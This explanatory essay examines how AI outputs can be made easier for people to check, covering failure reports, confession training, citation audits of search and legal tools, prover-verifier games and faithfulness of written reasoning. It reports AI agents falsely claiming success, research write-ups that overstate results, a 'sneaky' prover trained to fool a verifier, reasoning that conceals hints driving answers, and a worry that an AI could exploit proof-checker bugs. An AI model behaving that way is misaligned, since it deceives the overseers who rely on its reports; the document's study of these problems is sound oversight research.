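An agent that hasn't finished a task can report this or present the work as complete. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks. Its success rate is 70% however it reports the other 30. If it reports all 30 failures, the staff know where to step in, and every claim of success is true. If it reports only 10, the other 20 are among 90 claimed successes, and the staff have to check all 90 to find them.

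Pass-or-fail tests give a zero to an agent that honestly reports failure, and the same zero to one that is caught falsely claiming success. If the grader sometimes misses a failure, the false claim scores higher on average. This gives agents an incentive to claim success falsely, similar to the incentive to guess on factual questions. It may be stronger for agents, because a long piece of work is harder to grade than a date or a name.

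Agents sometimes attempt a task without the tools it requires, such as a search engine or a calculator. Ravikumar describes SimpleToolHalluBench, a test in which an agent has either no tools or only an irrelevant one, and should say that it can't do the task. Training models to reason made them invent or misuse tools more often, even when they trained only on mathematics problems that involved no tools. Instructions helped only a little, and further training against the behaviour made the models less useful.

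Misreporting also occurs in long research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Two models on one task can't show how common this is. Overstatement matters because the write-up is the quickest thing for a reviewer to read, and repeating the experiments would take a lot of time and money.

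In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after its normal answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They scored the report only on honesty and kept that score from affecting the answer's score, so the model was not penalized for admitting a shortcut. When the model misbehaved or its answer left out a shortcoming, it often admitted this in the report. Training made the reports modestly more honest.

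The method deals with failures that the model has noticed but left out of its answer, like the doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues found in written reasoning but not in final answers. It can't do much about failures the model hasn't noticed, because an agent that wrongly believes its experiment worked won't report that it failed. A confession also doesn't fix the failed task, but it helps a reviewer who reads it, or an operator who sets a rule to hold back any work that comes with a confession.

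## Citations a reader can check

When an agent reports its failures, a reviewer knows which work to redo, but somebody still has to check the rest. A citation can make that quicker by pointing to a document that shows whether a claim is right. It helps only if the document supports the claim, and a reader can't tell that from the link alone.

### Four questions about one citation

Suppose the law office asks its assistant how much notice a tenant must give. The assistant answers "60 days" and links to the tenant's lease, which is 90 pages long. The paralegal could ask four questions about that link:

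- Does the source exist? Yes, the link opens the lease.
- Does it support the claim? Yes, clause 41 requires 60 days' notice.
- Did the model rely on it? No. The model wrote "60 days" because most leases of this kind say so, and the software then looked for a document to attach.
- Can the reader find the passage quickly? No. The link opens page 1, and clause 41 is on page 72.

The model didn't use the lease, which does no harm here because the answer is right. But if the next lease requires 90 days, the model may write "60 days" again and still cite the lease, so the citation would lead to a real document that contradicts the claim.

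A reader can answer the other three questions by opening the link, but can't see what the model relied on, though the order in which the system works gives a clue. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* compares three methods for answering questions from hospital notes: the model cites sentences as it writes, adds citations to a finished answer, or receives only a chosen set of sentences and writes from those. The third method gives the most reason to think that the cited text shaped the answer, although the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

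### How to measure support

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of whether citations support an answer:

Citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements about the world

Citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose an answer makes ten statements. Six each have one citation that supports them, two each have one citation that doesn't, and two have none. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%.

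A system can do well on either measure by neglecting the other. If it cited every page on the web after every sentence, recall would be high but precision would be close to zero. If it made ten statements and cited a source only for the one it was surest of, precision would be 100% but recall would be 10%. Low recall leaves the reader to find sources for the uncited statements, while low precision wastes the reader's time on links that don't support what they're attached to.

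In the first large audit of this kind, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) in early 2023, and 34 people judged the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations (correlation −0.96). The researchers suggest that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made their sentences well supported but often irrelevant to the question. The study covered only four engines, so the correlation may reflect how those particular products worked.

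Neither measure shows whether a statement is true, because a source can be wrong or out of date and a statement without a citation can be right.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested nine newer configurations of AI search and "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report. They put 303 questions to each and reported results as of August 2025. An AI model judged whether each source supported each statement. For three search engines, 23–47% of the relevant statements had no support in any listed source, and 40–68% of the citations were accurate. The deep-research tools varied more:

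| | Relevant statements without support | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54% | 40% or 50% (the paper gives both) |
| YouChat Deep Research | 75% | 72% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90% | 62% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58% |

The extreme figures call for caution because the AI judge agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks). Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about six citations, three or four of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both results can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge considered irrelevant. The audit gives better evidence that a long list of sources doesn't guarantee support. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources (GPT-5 listed 18) but never cited about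 two thirds of its own.

Medical answers show a similar problem. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) evaluated seven models on 800 questions. Their method, SourceCheckup, uses an AI model to split each response into statements and compare every statement with every source the response lists, which produced 58,000 pairs. Depending on the model, 50–90% of responses contained at least one statement that their sources didn't support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

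If those unsupported statements occurred at random, only about a third of responses with three statements would be fully supported (0.7³ = 0.34), and even fewer of the longer ones. The actual share was slightly over half, so the unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain responses. A reviewer who finds one has reason to check the rest of that response.

In an earlier run of the method, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that only 40–70% of the links from models without web access led to a working page. GPT-4 with web search didn't invent links, but nearly half of its responses weren't fully supported by the sources they cited. The AI checker agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources.

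### Legal tools and news assistants

The difference between a source that exists and one that supports the claim matters a great deal in law, where companies have advertised their tools as free of hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools, which search a legal database before answering. They published their plan and 202 questions in advance, ran the questions between March and May 2024, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that didn't support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if it didn't address the question or gave no citation for its main claims.

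| | Right and properly cited | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% |

LexisNexis had promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues say this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real court decision that describes the law, but the court struck the law down in that decision. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open and understand the decision to notice the problem.

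LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when it answered from memory. Searching a database therefore probably reduces errors whether or not anybody reviews the answers, although the search tools also left many questions without a complete answer. A citation doesn't correct anything until a person or program compares it with the claim.

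These products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. The study is better evidence of how legal citations fail than of how often they fail today.

In a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of them and a significant problem with sources in 31%. The problems with sources included claims the cited source didn't support and answers with no sources.

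The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of their answers. But significant sourcing problems affected 15% of Copilot's and Perplexity's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's and 72% of Gemini's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that Gemini's answers were much harder to check.

A visible link may not support the claim it accompanies. In one answer, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information. The Radio France programme Gemini described was also satire. Even a source that supports a claim may be unsuitable, so *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats the source's adequacy for the reader's purpose as a separate question. Copilot, for example, said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC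 article from 2006.

Sourcing can improve quickly. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems fell over six months to 10–15% for three of the four assistants, though Gemini remained at 47%. AI models have advanced a great deal since all these tests, so the percentages shouldn't be read as current error rates.

### Whether citations help people catch errors

The audits counted bad citations, but they didn't test whether readers notice them. Citations could help a reviewer by making each check quicker, or they could make unchecked answers look more trustworthy.

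Suppose the paralegal has five hours to check 1,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong. If each check takes six minutes, the paralegal can check 50 answers at random and will find about 5 errors. If good citations cut each check to one minute, the paralegal can check 300 and find about 30. But if the paralegal is so reassured by the links that they check only 40 answers, they will find about 4 errors, fewer than without citations.

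Doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said in interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* that checking an AI's references gave them a sense of security. Some judged the answer by how reliable the source was and what methods it used. That is a sensible check, but a paper in a reputable journal may still not support the AI's claim, and interviews can't show whether the doctors caught more errors by checking references.

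Experiments described earlier suggest that people catch more of an AI's mistakes when they see the evidence itself, but not when they see something that only resembles it. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted far fewer wrong moves when they could see the AI's board. Longer explanations didn't help people spot wrong answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, and in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, AI-written explanations made people miss more wrong answers.

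Reading a passage from the source resembles seeing the board in the puzzle, while a list of links that nobody opens may work more like a long explanation. Neither the puzzle nor the study of explanation length involved citations, so this comparison is an inference. A direct test would show people the same answers with no citations, supporting citations or irrelevant ones, and count the wrong answers each group accepted. If irrelevant citations raised acceptance of wrong answers as much as supporting ones raised acceptance of right answers, readers would be responding to the presence of a link, not its content.

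### Making each check quicker

Checking AI answers can take a long time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10–30 minutes per medical review evaluating and fact-checking the answers in one set, and 15–60 minutes in another. Three of the four models they tested didn't provide citations even when asked.

The threshold rule from earlier shows what a quicker check is worth. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and replacing a wrong answer with a right one gains 2 units. A check that always catches errors then gains 0.2 units on average. If the reviewer has to search a 90-page lease, which takes effort worth 0.5 units, they should accept the answer unchecked. If the assistant shows clause 41 beside its answer, and checking takes effort worth only 0.1 units, they should check every answer. A quicker check can therefore reduce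 the final number of errors even if the AI is no more accurate.

The displayed passage has to be genuine. In the EBU study, journalists found significant errors in the quotations of 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations. In an answer about a refuse workers' strike, Perplexity attributed invented statements to a trade union and to Birmingham City Council. Software can largely prevent this by copying the passage from the source instead of letting the model write it out, or by searching the source for the exact words.

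Even an exact quotation can mislead without its context. The Missouri decision describes the camping law, so a short extract could appear to confirm what Lexis+ AI said. A reviewer therefore benefits from also having a link to the exact passage, so they can read the surrounding paragraphs and find out what the court decided.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and show where sources contradict each other. A log of the pages an agent visited doesn't do this, because the reader still has to work out which page supports which claim. Splitting an answer into claims also shows how much there is to check. In the legal study, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. Magesh and colleagues note that longer answers take more time to verify and have more chances to contain an error.

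A precise link is useless if the reader can't open it. When Venkit and colleagues tried to download the pages that AI search tools cited, about 15% of the downloads failed because the pages were behind a paywall or no longer available.

### A proposed protocol for accountants

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, turn these ideas into a procedure. It is a proposal from November 2026, and they have not yet tested whether it improves accountants' decisions. The full version has four stages:

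1. The accountant records an estimate, the evidence for it and a level of confidence before seeing the AI's output.
2. The AI gives a conclusion and a reason for each claim, with the location of the source. It also lists missing information and unresolved assumptions.
3. The accountant compares the evidence and the reasoning, and records any disagreement.
4. The accountant writes and signs the final conclusion, which can differ from the AI's.

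Under the protocol, a reference from the model doesn't count as verified evidence. The accountant must be able to open the source and check whether it supports the claim, and the record flags references that are broken or don't support the claim. The AI can't describe its stated confidence as calibrated unless somebody has tested that confidence on separate cases.

For a figure in a table, the reference has to identify the document and its version, the page, table, row and column, and the period, currency and unit. Huang and colleagues show why a page number isn't enough. They searched the 2024 annual reports of the British bank Barclays and two other banks for particular figures. One figure, from the Barclays report, was a £36 million allowance for losses on UK home loans in "Stage 1", an accounting category. The top search result was a different page of the same report that also mentioned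 home loans, Stage 1, 2024 and £36 million. But on that page £36 million was the total of a separate adjustment, and the Stage 1 amount was £7 million. A reader could have caught the mistake by checking the row and column headings, but not by looking only for the number.

An ordinary keyword search ranked the intended page first for 13 of 18 figures and in the top three for all 18. Adding a simple filter that required the number, period and unit to appear on the same page didn't change either result, because a page can contain all three without connecting them.

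More detailed records also have limits. The researchers built a program that checks whether a reference is complete and consistent, then deliberately gave it a record whose written claim named one measure while its structured fields described another, and the record passed. The program can detect a figure that doesn't match the request in the structured fields, but it can't check whether those fields express what the accountant meant.

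Checking a precise reference may not be easy for people either. Two people who reported accounting backgrounds each checked the same 18 references, and they recorded at least one discrepancy or uncertainty in 16 of their 36 responses. Nobody independently established the right answers, so the problems could have come from the references, the checkers or the form they used.

The protocol could also make decisions worse. Huang and colleagues warn that accountants might complete the checks as a formality or become attached to a mistaken first estimate. The procedure may also take more time than it is worth. They outline an experiment that would compare accountants who must complete the checks with others who see the same AI output without doing the checks.

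### What a source can't settle

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that citations let people verify what sources say but not how an AI reasons about them. In their example, a software engineer who uses an AI to review code can check a claim about a programming tool against its documentation. But no document shows whether the AI is right to prefer one design over another, and that preference could come from expert practice or from bad habits in its training data. They argue that reasoning and judgment are among an AI's most valuable abilities, so citations leave out much of what matters. They propose a written record of the reasoning pattern, the evidence for it and its limits, which people could inspect and approve for later use.

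The objection is right about what citations can prove, as an example from the legal study shows. Lexis+ AI generated an answer stating that a federal appeals court had not settled which test of causation applies to a type of employment claim, and the answer cited real decisions on both sides. But one was the most recent ruling with authority over the question, and the others were older rulings from lower courts. The answer gave these decisions the wrong weight, and a reader could find the mistake only by knowing which court's decision took priority.

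But most professional work mixes claims that can be checked against a source with matters of judgment, and Huang and colleagues propose separating the two. In their example, an accountant has to decide whether a company is likely to stay in business. The accountant can check a loan's amount, date and conditions against the signed agreement, but has to judge whether a manager's email is credible evidence that new funding is coming. A citation still lets the accountant confirm that the email exists and that the AI described it accurately, which leaves more time to decide whether to believe the email.

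Citations are least helpful when an answer leaves something out. Venkit and colleagues included 168 questions on disputed public issues and counted an answer as one-sided if it didn't contain points both for and against. GPT-5 Deep Research had the most accurate citations of the tools they tested, but 55% of its answers to these questions were one-sided. A reviewer could open every link in such an answer and find that each one supports its claim, but would need to know the subject already or search beyond the cited sources to discover the missing argument.

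## Reasoning a person can follow

A citation shows a reviewer what is in a source, but the reviewer may also need to know whether the AI's conclusion follows from it. Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes in thousands of words. Whether this helps the reviewer depends on the kind of reasoning.

### Readable, faithful and checkable

Reasoning is *readable* if a person can follow it, *faithful* if it reflects how the system produced the answer, and *checkable* if a reader can use it to tell whether the answer is wrong. Reasoning can have any one of these properties without the other two.

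Suppose the law office asks its assistant for the last day to appeal a judgment. The assistant writes, "Courts enforce appeal deadlines strictly and rarely grant extensions, so the client should file by 14 March." The answer is readable, but it leaves out the length of the appeal period and the day it began, so the paralegal can't check the date. If the model copied the date from an old email in the file, the reasoning isn't faithful either.

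Another model might work out the date in a string of abbreviations and half-finished sums. If deleting these notes changes the answer, the model was relying on them, so they are faithful. But the paralegal can't read them, and they may leave out the step that contains the mistake. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and its opposite, in which anyone can check the reasoning but the model didn't use it.

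Some proofs can be checked even though a person can't follow them. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language, and it rejects any proof with an invalid step. An AI can generate a Lean proof millions of lines long, which no person could read in full and which need not resemble how the AI found the result.

A reviewer who only wants to know whether one answer is right doesn't need faithfulness. If an AI says that 8,051 isn't a prime number because 83 × 97 = 8,051, the reviewer can check the multiplication with a calculator, however the AI found the factors. Faithfulness matters more when the reviewer wants to predict how the system will handle the next case, or can't check the answer and has to judge the method instead.

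### When explanations help a reviewer

Readable explanations often make people trust an AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations led to no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

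In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions under which explanations do help. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with suggestions from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easier to check. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation itself was and how much money was at stake, as the threshold rule from earlier predicts.

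Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most don't. For example, a bank's system might highlight the words in a loan application that most affected its prediction. A loan officer can then see what influenced the system, but can't tell from the highlighted words whether the applicant will repay.

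Results from experiments with language models are mostly consistent with this, including the two described earlier in which explanations didn't help people spot wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues similarly reported that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, so this supports Fok and Weld's argument.

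An AI can also describe what might be wrong with an answer instead of defending it. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. From a criticism such as "the summary leaves out the second witness", the reader knows what to look for in the original text. But a criticism could also persuade a careless reader to reject a good summary, so a full test would count those mistakes too.

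### A game that trains for checkability

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. The best-known attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI. In the paper, "legibility" means roughly what this section calls checkability, which is whether a reader can tell if the solution is right, regardless of how the model reached it.

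In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those of a less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where a reviewer could do the most good.

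The researchers' remedy is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, which took about a thousandth as much computation to train. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
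3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start the next round with a fresh prover and verifier.

The reward that worked best compares the verifier's score for a solution, V, with the average score for that problem:

| Role | Right, V above average | Wrong, V above average | V at or below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | V − average | average − V | −1 |
| Sneaky | average − V | V − average | −1 |

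A helpful prover therefore loses a full point for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing. This penalty pushes it towards solutions a weaker model can follow.

Training includes a sneaky role because a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, much as training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did the rest correctly, and got 75. After the verifier trains on such solutions, the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another.

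Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems. These results come from 75 people and about 16,000 judgments. The evidence that people also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

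The game's outcome also depends on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow.

### The accuracy paid for legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". OpenAI says the game kept half of the improvement in accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

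A loss of accuracy that large can cancel out the benefit to a reviewer. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging the less legible solutions, so suppose the reviewer misjudges 20% of those and 10% of the legible ones, then correctly redoes every answer they reject. The last column shows the results if legibility did not reduce accuracy.

| | Trained only for accuracy (80% right) | Trained in the game (60% right) | Legible with no loss (80% right) |
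|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with nobody reviewing | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer accepts | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Right answers the reviewer rejects | 160 | 60 | 80 |
| Answers to redo | 320 | 420 | 260 |

With these numbers, the reviewer lets through 40 errors from either of the first two models, and the legible model creates more work. The reviewer rejects fewer right answers from the legible model, which is an advantage if redoing an answer can introduce a mistake. Without a reviewer, the legible model is worse. The benefit to the reviewer is clear only in the last column.

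The loss may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn its solution into something people can check. Kim and Lee built such a system. Their "translator" is rewarded for keeping the original answer. Convincing the verifier raises its reward if that answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong.

On primary-school mathematics, the original model's solutions were right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A model trained in a version of the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that their version of the ordinary game didn't let the model reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor result.

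A translator model writes an argument for an answer that another model has already found, so the argument is easier to check but need not reflect how the answer was reached. This is acceptable in mathematics, where an argument can be judged on its own. It would be less acceptable for a hiring decision, where a tidy justification could hide the system's actual reason for preferring one candidate.

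A highly accurate model can still write reasoning that helps weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to help the weaker models less, but only weakly (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked 11th at helping weaker models, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the four most accurate, ranked first.

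The researchers used only reasoning that led to right answers, and the readers were AI models, so these rankings don't show how well people would spot errors. Some of the reasoning that helped weaker models most was long and repetitive, which could make it tiring for a person to check.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A reviewer can't assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually didn't mention it. A reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer without learning that the model had used the hint.

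Yu and colleagues tested whether rewarding right answers makes reasoning more faithful. They cut a model's reasoning short at many points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability barely changed, the answer didn't depend on the reasoning. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, with and without the original question. If the second model reached the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own.

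They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Its answers came to depend less on its reasoning for 19 of them, and the reasoning became less sufficient for 17. Where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so in many cases it didn't need to reason. Both scores rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

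This suggests that written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, although results from a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles are weak evidence about the best current systems. The problem also seems fixable, since the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers added rewards for both properties.

### Supervising steps instead of results

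In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued that developers should build AI systems from steps people can understand, and supervise those steps instead of rewarding only the final result. For the appeal deadline, a developer would check that the system found the date of the judgment, looked up the right period, counted the days and allowed for holidays.

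One reason to check an AI's reasoning is that people often can't observe the result in time. Nobody can reward an AI for correctly predicting the effects of a pension reform until decades later, but an economist can examine its argument today. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that a system trained on results may find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, which nobody will notice if they don't understand its steps.

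Kirchner and colleagues' game addresses the obvious objection of cost, because it needs only the right final answers. They describe earlier work, in which people labelled each step of a solution, as expensive. Rewarding only final answers can also produce mostly sound steps. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports on a model trained this way. In 1,768 attempts that reached the right answer, 94.6% of the steps were true and followed logically, compared with 98.2% for a model trained on worked proofs.

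The gap adds up over a whole argument, which is what a reviewer reads. The attempts averaged 50.5 steps, so solutions with right answers from the model trained on results contained an average of 2.7 faulty steps. At the same length, those from the model trained on proofs would average 0.9. A reviewer who rejected every solution containing a faulty step would reject many right answers from either model, and more from the one trained on results.

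Supervising steps can also go wrong if it rewards a model for how its reasoning looks. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this could make the model less accurate and teach it to hide its intentions. Its reasoning would then become easier to read but less faithful. The separate translator they suggest partly avoids this problem, because the first model isn't rewarded for how its reasoning looks.

A further objection is that people may reject good steps because they don't understand them. For example, in 2026 an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, describes the proof's central construction as "some alien craziness". A supervisor who approved only familiar steps might have stopped the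 system before it reached that construction.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematics now has many results that machines have checked but people don't yet understand. When OpenAI released the Unique Games proof in October 2026, along with hundreds of other results, almost no one had understood any of the proofs. The Unique Games proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, but Moshkovitz found the written paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited irrelevant work and scattered its key claims, and she had to ask another AI model to piece some of them together.

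The following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean proof has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, with no breaks, would take more than six months.

A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to read the proof. They do have to confirm that the statement Lean checked, which is far shorter than the proof, is the one mathematicians meant. They also have to trust Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. But by then people had retracted several AI results that had no Lean proof, and none that had one.

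Many mathematicians want more than a guarantee that a theorem is true. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but say solving problems is a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Traditionally, a solution to a famous problem has brought new ideas, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn them from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions too quickly to write them up properly, and the medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts will displace this work.

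In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He argues that groups of mathematicians can interpret AI proofs afterwards, as they have done with human ones.

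The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows that this can happen quickly. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually can't answer with exponentially fewer queries to the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced a proof that the company's research system had found using an Anthropic model, along with a complete Lean version. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) gives two reasons to believe the proof: it had a Lean version, and human experts had gone through the argument and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition for other researchers. Aaronson, who co-authored the conjecture, had not yet understood the proof.

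One such case doesn't resolve the medallists' worry about volume. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof, and AI systems will keep producing new results in the meantime.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct proof. After the Aaronson-Ambainis announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which most experts already doubted, and doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers. The Lean proof couldn't have settled that dispute, because it shows that the theorem is true but not what the theorem means for quantum computers.

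## Whether properties that help reviewers also remove the need for them

Lean lets a program check a proof that no person has read, so the property that makes such a proof easy to verify also makes a human verifier unnecessary. Stated confidence, citations and written reasoning may have a similar effect. The argument that improving them favours oversight over autonomy has three premises:

1. These properties give a person information about an answer without changing the answer.
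2. A system without a reviewer has nobody to use that information, so it gains nothing.
3. An improvement that helps only reviewed systems makes review more worthwhile compared with letting the AI act alone.

If the argument worked, developers could support oversight just by choosing which properties to improve. Abstention is an exception, because an AI that withholds a wrong answer prevents an error whether or not anyone reviews its work. The bigger problem is that software can also use the information that helps reviewers. For example, a one-line rule can send out every answer above a certain confidence and hold back the rest.

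### Sending out the confident answers

System B marks 30 of its 100 answers as doubtful, including 18 of its 20 errors. The law office can therefore send out the other 70 without review at an error rate of about 2.9%. System A is just as accurate overall but gives no useful signal about which answers are doubtful, so the error rate for its unreviewed answers would be 20%.

How much the office can automate depends on the error rate it will accept in unreviewed answers. System C in the table gets 86 answers right but doesn't mark any as doubtful.

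| Highest error rate the office accepts | A: answers out of 100 it can send unreviewed | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 15% | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With an error limit of 15%, the office can add 18 of B's doubtful answers, picked at random, to the 70 unmarked ones. At 3%, only B allows any automation. C would need to be right 97% of the time to meet the same limit, so a better confidence signal can extend autonomy as much as a large gain in accuracy. At 1%, the signal doesn't help, because B has only two levels of confidence and even its unmarked answers are wrong too often.

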